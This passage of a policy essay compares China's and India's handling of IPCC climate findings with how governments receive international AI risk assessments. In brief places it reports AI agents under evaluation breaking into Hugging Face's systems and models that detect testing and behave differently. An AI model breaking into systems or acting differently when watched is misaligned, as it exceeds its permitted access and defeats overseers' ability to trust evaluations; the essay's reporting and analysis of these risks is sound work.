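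Rich countries' behaviour gives the complaint some support. CarbonCopy, a climate newsletter, observes that in IPCC meetings developed countries emphasise the potential for cutting emissions but avoid discussing adaptation and historical responsibility. Nobody concludes from this that Germany or Canada doubts the physics, and India can likewise read the science selectively while accepting it.

This explanation fits India much better than China. Chinese delegates disputed human causation while Chinese scientists were co-chairing the group that assessed it, so exclusion does not convincingly explain the delegates' position. China's objections in Bangkok to the cost estimates and emissions data were closer to India's.

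### How China does on the four tests

Timing gives the best evidence that some Chinese beliefs changed. Between 2001 and 2007, China's emissions rose so fast that they were about to pass America's, which gave Beijing more to lose by admitting that emissions cause warming. If the government had considered only that, it should have resisted harder in 2007 than in 2001. Instead it approved a stronger finding, a few weeks after its own scientists had published the first national assessment. Pressure at the meeting can explain why the delegation gave way when it did, but it does not explain as well why the government issued a national climate programme four months later that treated the damage from warming as fact.

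In those years China also expressed more worry about climate change at home than abroad. Its national assessments, written for domestic readers, seem honest. Chen's summary of them lists falling yields of wheat and maize and less water in the northern rivers, but also rising yields of single-season rice and crops moving further north. Meanwhile, China's negotiators conceded as little as they could. If China had accepted the science only to please foreigners or to claim money, it should have expressed more alarm at the summits than at home.

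The record on who would pay is mixed. China used the history of emissions when that history helped its case, but it weakened the same case by disputing that humans were causing climate change, so it was not simply choosing the findings that served its interests.

There is little evidence of *sacrifice*. Conrad describes a "no regrets" limit, meaning that China took only measures that made economic sense anyway. In 2010, when it looked likely to miss its energy target, the government went beyond that limit, making enormous last-minute efforts to save energy despite significant economic costs. Conrad treats this as a short-term fix. It may reflect Chinese officials' commitment to meeting a published target rather than concern for the climate.

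These results suggest that Chinese officials became more convinced of the danger between the late 1990s and 2007, and that new interests made them more willing to act on it. The timing and the national assessments are evidence of the change in belief, but the record doesn't show how large that change was or how many officials shared it.

### How India does on the four tests

India's beliefs changed less. In 1991, before carbon credits existed or any treaty had set targets, its negotiators accepted that emissions cause warming and based their demands on that. The government only later became willing to promise anything. It made its first promise in 2007, when the IPCC published an assessment but pressure was also growing over the treaty that would follow Kyoto, so the timing does little to show whether beliefs or interests prompted it.

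India sounded more worried abroad than at home, the reverse of China. In 1995 its environment minister told foreign governments that the scientific evidence was disturbing, yet according to Biermann, global environmental problems were a low domestic priority in that decade. One would expect this contrast if India valued the danger mainly as an argument, but also if it was a poor country with more urgent problems.

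Two episodes help distinguish principle from self-interest in India's position on who would pay. In 1991 India proposed an emissions ceiling that would one day have bound it too, and in 2009 Jairam Ramesh rejected a glacier forecast that would have helped India's case. Neither is decisive, because India left the level of the ceiling open and Ramesh had political reasons for attacking the IPCC. Most of India's other positions fit both its principles and its interests, so they don't help distinguish the two.

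India's recent spending is more informative. For years India said that poor countries would act if rich ones paid. Nachiappan writes that after the 2015 Paris summit, it concluded that the money and technology were unlikely to come, and went ahead by tying emissions cuts to industrial policy. It now has over 200 gigawatts of renewable capacity, producing about a quarter of its electricity, and invests roughly $40 to 50 billion a year in clean energy. If India had talked of danger only to claim money, it should have lost interest when the money didn't arrive.

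But solar power had become cheap by then, and India wanted factories of its own. It imposes tariffs and other barriers on Chinese equipment, and according to Nachiappan and colleagues it cut the imported share of its solar cells and modules from about 90 percent in 2022 to 60 percent in 2024. A government that cared only about emissions would buy the cheapest panels, but India accepts a more expensive transition in return for jobs and security. Coal still produces about 70 percent of its power. These choices reflect several aims, which may include limiting climate change.

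### Why public opinion is a poor guide

Opinion surveys are a poor measure of whether beliefs changed. The answers depend heavily on wording. More people will agree that the climate is changing than that humans are the main cause. An interviewer who first explains global warming to a villager who has never heard the term may record a polite answer rather than a belief. In China, respondents may also repeat what they take to be the official view, in which case the survey results reflect the government's position rather than explain it.

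Even a perfect survey of the public would be weak evidence of what ministers believe. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, and Indian voters have many reasons besides climate to choose a party. Public and government views can also diverge, as the growth of online scepticism in China suggests.

Experts are closer to policy. *A Shared Understanding of India's Climate Policy?* (2021), a survey of Indian climate experts, noted widespread agreement on the urgent need for action, alongside concerns about the United Nations' goal of climate neutrality by 2050. Evidently, people can agree about the danger and still disagree about deadlines. But the surveyed experts may have no more access to the cabinet than those Kandlikar and Sagar met in the 1990s.

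### Records that would separate belief from interest

Belief and interest were probably never independent. When Chinese officials came to expect more droughts and floods, preventing them became an economic interest. Bureaucratic interests also shaped beliefs. Conrad describes ministries from forestry to civil aviation setting up climate units in the 1990s because they feared losing jurisdiction to rivals. The units then gathered information and built expertise, and an official who joined one to get promoted could become his ministry's most convinced advocate.

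Rietig found the same mixture among negotiators. Over several years from 2009, she interviewed representatives of 26 countries, most of them civil servants. The scientific consensus had brought their beliefs together, and they agreed that governments should cut emissions and adapt, but they still interpreted the same findings differently according to their political objectives. People who attend climate summits may be more convinced of the science than their colleagues at home, and 26 countries cannot represent every country. Still, the result suggests that persuading a government of the science removes less of the disagreement than scientists tend to hope.

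She also found that expert advice matters most before a government has fixed its position. The most useful records would therefore be those from before a meeting. For China, they include the letter of June 2005 to the Central Committee, the instructions to the delegation that went to Paris in January 2007, and the comments on the draft report that other departments submitted but the meteorological agency did not send on. The instructions could show whether the delegates really doubted the evidence, or accepted it and were bargaining over wording they thought would hurt China after 2012.

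For India, the equivalent papers would be the environment ministry's files on the 1991 draft treaty and on the pledges of 2007 to 2010. If officials discussed monsoon failure and sea-level rise in them before turning to the negotiations, that would suggest changed beliefs. If they discussed only what other countries might offer, that would suggest changed interests.

Interviews with retired officials could fill some gaps, although people tend to remember being convinced earlier than they were. Asking what they read, what they advised and who disagreed would therefore work better than asking when they became convinced. It would also help to put the same questions to a planner and a meteorologist who sat in the same meeting. The most valuable witnesses would be officials who argued for acceptance when their own agency stood to lose from it.

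## How rival governments receive assessments of AI

Records of the IPCC's approval sessions show which sentences China and India wanted to change. No similar record exists for artificial intelligence, because the two international bodies that now assess it don't ask governments to approve their text. A government can therefore welcome a report without committing itself to any of its findings.

### The two assessments

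*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) made an early proposal for a Commission on Frontier AI, which would bring experts together to build a scientific consensus, with the IPCC as one possible model. That November, governments at the Bletchley Park summit in England started a more modest project, an expert report on the most capable AI systems. The British government commissioned the report's latest edition and houses the secretariat in its AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

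Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and leads its team of more than 30 writers. Governments and international organizations nominate a separate advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to do with the comments. The report lists China and India among the countries that nominated advisers, but not the United States.

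An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in May 2024, and the first full report followed in January 2025. Its 96 expert contributors acknowledged that they still disagreed on major questions. The team issued updates that October and November because AI was changing so quickly. The second full report came out in February 2026.

The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Assembly appointed 40 experts recommended by the Secretary-General, including two from the United States, two from China and one from India, for three years from February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, and neither governments nor UN officials approve what they write. The panel released a preliminary report in July, about four months after its first meeting (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).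 Its members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal, will follow instructions. They warned that risk management was falling so far behind that the results could be catastrophic.

In September the panel published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, stopping those agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

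The two bodies share some of their experts. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. A sceptical government therefore has some reason to treat agreement between the two bodies as less than two independent opinions.

### What the three governments dispute

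The American position changed with the administration. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". At a summit in Paris in February 2025, her successor, J. D. Vance, said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) quotes both to argue that such summits are too political to produce a scientific consensus. The United States had supported the 2025 safety report. It commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to endorse the final version. It has not made clear whether it objected to the contents or was withdrawing from international commitments.

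The United States openly objected to the UN panel on AI. When the General Assembly met to appoint the members, the American delegate insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel and an associated series of intergovernmental talks a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said the UN should not "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, and its mandate bars it from prescribing policy. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reported a vote of 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China and Russia, WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

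The American government seems to believe that AI poses severe risks. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess what the model could do. It had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because they might be used in cyberattacks. Like China in 2006, the United States seems more worried at home than it admits abroad, and it mainly disputes the UN's right to assess the risks.

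China voted for the panel. After the vote, its delegate urged the members to treat capacity-building, which means helping countries develop their own expertise and infrastructure, as a "core issue". The delegate also wanted the panel's work to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. China's state news agency, Xinhua, covered the July report in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), which quoted Bengio's statement that science could not rule out "catastrophic harm". The story mostly repeats a press release, so it is weak evidence of what the leadership thinks, but editors could easily have cut the warning if they had wanted to hide it.

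India's clearest statement is a foreword to the 2026 safety report by Ashwini Vaishnaw, its minister for electronics and information technology. He called safety and security "critical priorities" and supported testing models for dangerous capabilities. He added that "fair access to compute and data" was also essential for India and the global South. (Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI.) India was about to host the summit where the report would be presented, so the foreword was unlikely to criticise it. The UN's summary of the February vote quotes no Indian delegate. India was not one of the four countries that opposed the appointments or abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

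China and India also speak through the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. When the General Assembly created the panel, Iraq's delegate spoke for the bloc and called for "full inclusion of developing countries" in governing AI, citing sovereignty and equity. He warned that the bloc's flexibility did not mean it was retreating from its demand for capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

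| What a government could contest | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether severe risks exist | Not disputed | Not disputed; minister supports "dangerous capability thresholds" | Not disputed; has limited access to some models |
| How likely they are | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position, but prefers to discuss opportunity |
| Who is responsible | No country blamed | No country blamed | No country blamed |
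| Who may take part | Countries at all stages of development | Developing countries, through the bloc | Rejects the UN's role |
| Who gets the technology | Capacity-building is a "core issue" | Wants "fair access to compute and data" | Opposes UN interference in strategic technologies |

The table covers the two Assembly debates, the summits and Vaishnaw's foreword. Its "not disputed" entries are weaker evidence of acceptance than they would be in climate policy, because nobody has asked a Chinese or American delegate to agree on the probability of losing control of an AI system. China's doubts about attributing warming to human activity became visible in Paris in 2007 because delegates had to agree on the words "very likely".

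### Assessments made at home

During the dispute over Himalayan glaciers, India's own scientific network gave its environment minister findings he could defend in parliament. National assessments of AI might do the same for ministers who distrust a report with a British secretariat. In a related proposal, summarized in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis called for several complementary reports with different contributors, because states differ in their priorities and expertise.

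Indian scientists could study glaciers and measure gas from rice fields themselves, but most of the evidence about advanced AI is inside companies. According to the UN panel, private firms produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, and American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 worldwide. The companies design most of the safety tests, and officials mainly see the results that developers choose to share. An Indian institute can test a finished product from outside, but it cannot inspect the training data or unreleased models.

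Rivalry between the United States and China, the leading developers of AI, makes it harder for either government to trust the other's assessments. American scientists can use satellites to check Chinese claims about glaciers, but neither country is likely to let the other examine its most capable AI models. A reassuring assessment by either country of its own AI would therefore convince few people in the other's government.

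India can do some useful research without anyone's permission. The panel found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may miss local kinds of fraud. A laboratory in Chennai could measure this for Tamil, much as the Indian Methane Campaign measured Indian paddies. It could also study models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. India would learn more about the systems its people use, though not much about the ones that worry Bengio most.

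### Who writes the reports

China increasingly accepted that humans are causing global warming in the same years that it took a larger part in writing IPCC reports, although it is unclear which caused which. The AI safety report would do badly by the IPCC's standard that every chapter team should include an author from a developing country. Of the 24 people in the 2026 edition's writing group, 22 list affiliations in North America or Europe, one works for Concordia AI, a Beijing organization, and one is independent. None lists an Indian affiliation. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing advised the team, and an Indian industry association was among the reviewers, but advisers and reviewers do not decide what goes in the report.

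The UN panel has a much broader membership, but this did not win over the United States, which has as many members on it as China. China's delegation had likewise contested climate findings in sessions that a Chinese scientist co-chaired. Including a country's scientists as authors seems to help most when its government objects to being left out, whereas the United States objected to the panel's existence.

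Governments also worried about panel members' institutional ties, not only their nationality. Ukraine abstained in February partly because the Russian member had links to a state-owned bank. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, says those countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and a larger say in nominating experts, which rich countries fiercely opposed. Almost everyone agreed that technology companies should not influence the panel. Yet four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms.

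Climate assessment offers little guidance on whether an AI panel should include company experts. A meteorologist can learn nearly everything relevant about the atmosphere at a university or a public institute, but many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies being assessed. Excluding them would make the panel more independent but less well informed. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage the problem. Those rules can require experts to disclose who pays them, though companies could still withhold what their experts know.

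### Agreed facts and disputed burdens

Governments that agreed on the physics of warming still fought over the IPCC's mitigation reports because they disagreed about who should cut emissions and who should pay. If governments agreed on the dangers of AI, similar questions would remain open, such as who should slow down, who should pay for testing and who may use the most capable systems.

Even the facts about AI are harder to agree on than those about climate. Thermometer records go back to the nineteenth century, but nobody has a comparable record of loss of control over AI. Some models can detect when researchers are testing them and behave differently, so test results may not reflect how they behave in use. Evidence on more ordinary harms varies by country. The UN panel cites American data showing that young workers' employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, and Danish data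 showing almost no effect. A government could sincerely doubt the severe forecasts even if it had nothing to gain from doing so.

Responsibility for harm from AI is also difficult to count. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so officials can add up tonnes by country. But if an American company releases a model, somebody in a second country removes its safeguards and a criminal in a third uses it to rob people in a fourth, there is no agreed unit for dividing the blame. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) complains that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, though he acknowledges that elsewhere in its report the panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. His objection resembles India's objection to the emissions charts, because in both cases an early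 technical choice affects whom readers hold responsible.

China and India have so far based their equity argument about AI on access rather than blame, which helps India more than China. China speaks alongside the developing countries, but it is one of the two leading developers of AI. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 percent and the rest of the world has 10 percent. China has about 17 percent of the world's people, so it is already close to an equal share. A rule of equal shares per person, which favoured both countries in 1991, would now give India a large claim and China hardly any.

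A more basic difference is what governments gain by accepting the science. Proof that emissions cause warming strengthened poor countries' claims on rich ones, whereas proof that an AI system is dangerous gives its owner a reason to withhold it, as the American restrictions on new models show. Stronger evidence of danger may therefore hurt India. Governments also cannot share AI the way Ding Zhongli's group proposed to share the carbon budget. Dividing a fixed budget differently adds no emissions, but giving more people the weights of a dangerous model can add to the danger, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back.

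Capacity-building avoids part of this conflict. The panel judged poor countries especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because they have fewer means of coping with it. Paying for their testing laboratories and cyber defences would reduce that vulnerability without spreading dangerous models. China's and India's statements on capacity-building are vague enough to cover both this kind of funding and access to the best chips and models. A warning about severe risks strengthens the case for the funding but weakens the case for access.

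### Control of the timetable

India, Saudi Arabia and others have been able to delay the next IPCC reports because governments set the schedule. They have less control over the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has to report every year. Its next annual report is due in time for intergovernmental talks in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Panel members can also publish briefs when they like, and they released their brief on the Hugging Face incident as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly.

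Governments could still slow the panel down. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation have provided its funding, and its members' terms end in February 2029. Governments could not agree on its rules of procedure, so the founding resolution left them undefined. Britain has asked the panel to publish its procedures, including how it handles disagreement among members.

A delay would do more harm in AI than in climate science, because AI changes faster. A report on glaciers is still mostly right a year later, but in July the panel reported that the best AI score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had risen from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months.

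But AI companies and their governments are better placed than delegates to cause such a delay. A company decides when outsiders may see a new model, and its government may ask it to wait, as Washington did with GPT-5.6. That request had sensible security reasons, but it also meant that American officials could learn what the model did before the UN's experts or anyone in Beijing or Delhi. In climate science, other countries' scientists can keep measuring the temperature even if governments postpone an IPCC report.

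### Whether government approval would be too slow

An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. The UN's AI panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would double at least eleven times in six and a half years, growing more than 2,000-fold. Nobody knows whether the trend will last, but even a few doublings would make a report's description of AI out of date before governments had finished reviewing it.

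Requiring governments to approve a report also lets them weaken what experts write. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, says the IPCC's consensus rule exposes the panel to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates. Participants expected an AI body to face similar pressure, because developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to make their systems look safe.

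Government approval takes up very little of the six or seven years an IPCC assessment takes. The longest approval session in the IPCC's history lasted about two weeks. Most of the time goes on drafting and on rounds of review, which are meant to catch mistakes. Oweke points out that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. An AI panel that made an error like the IPCC's 2035 date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers would lose credibility with the governments that trust it least. Oweke also warns that governments may ignore experts who work in complete isolation from them. Pouget and Dennis wanted policymakers involved for this reason, and wanted the UN panel to cover benefits as well as risks so that more states would take an interest. Governments could in principle spend a week each year approving a ten-page summary.

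Speed is therefore a weaker objection than the veto. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, an AI summary would need the agreement of the United States, which voted against the panel's membership, and of China, whose companies compete with American ones. They might agree only on sentences that committed neither to anything. Bommasani would rather have scientists work out a consensus among themselves through NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and limit the safety report to collecting evidence. That would avoid the veto, but it wouldn't give Indian or Chinese officials any more reason to regard the result as theirs.

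As a compromise, governments could comment on drafts without approving them, and the panel could publish the comments with its replies, as the IPCC does. This could add as little as a few weeks. The comments would also show which findings each government disputes, and whether American, Chinese and Indian officials object to the evidence of danger or to what others might ask of them because of it.
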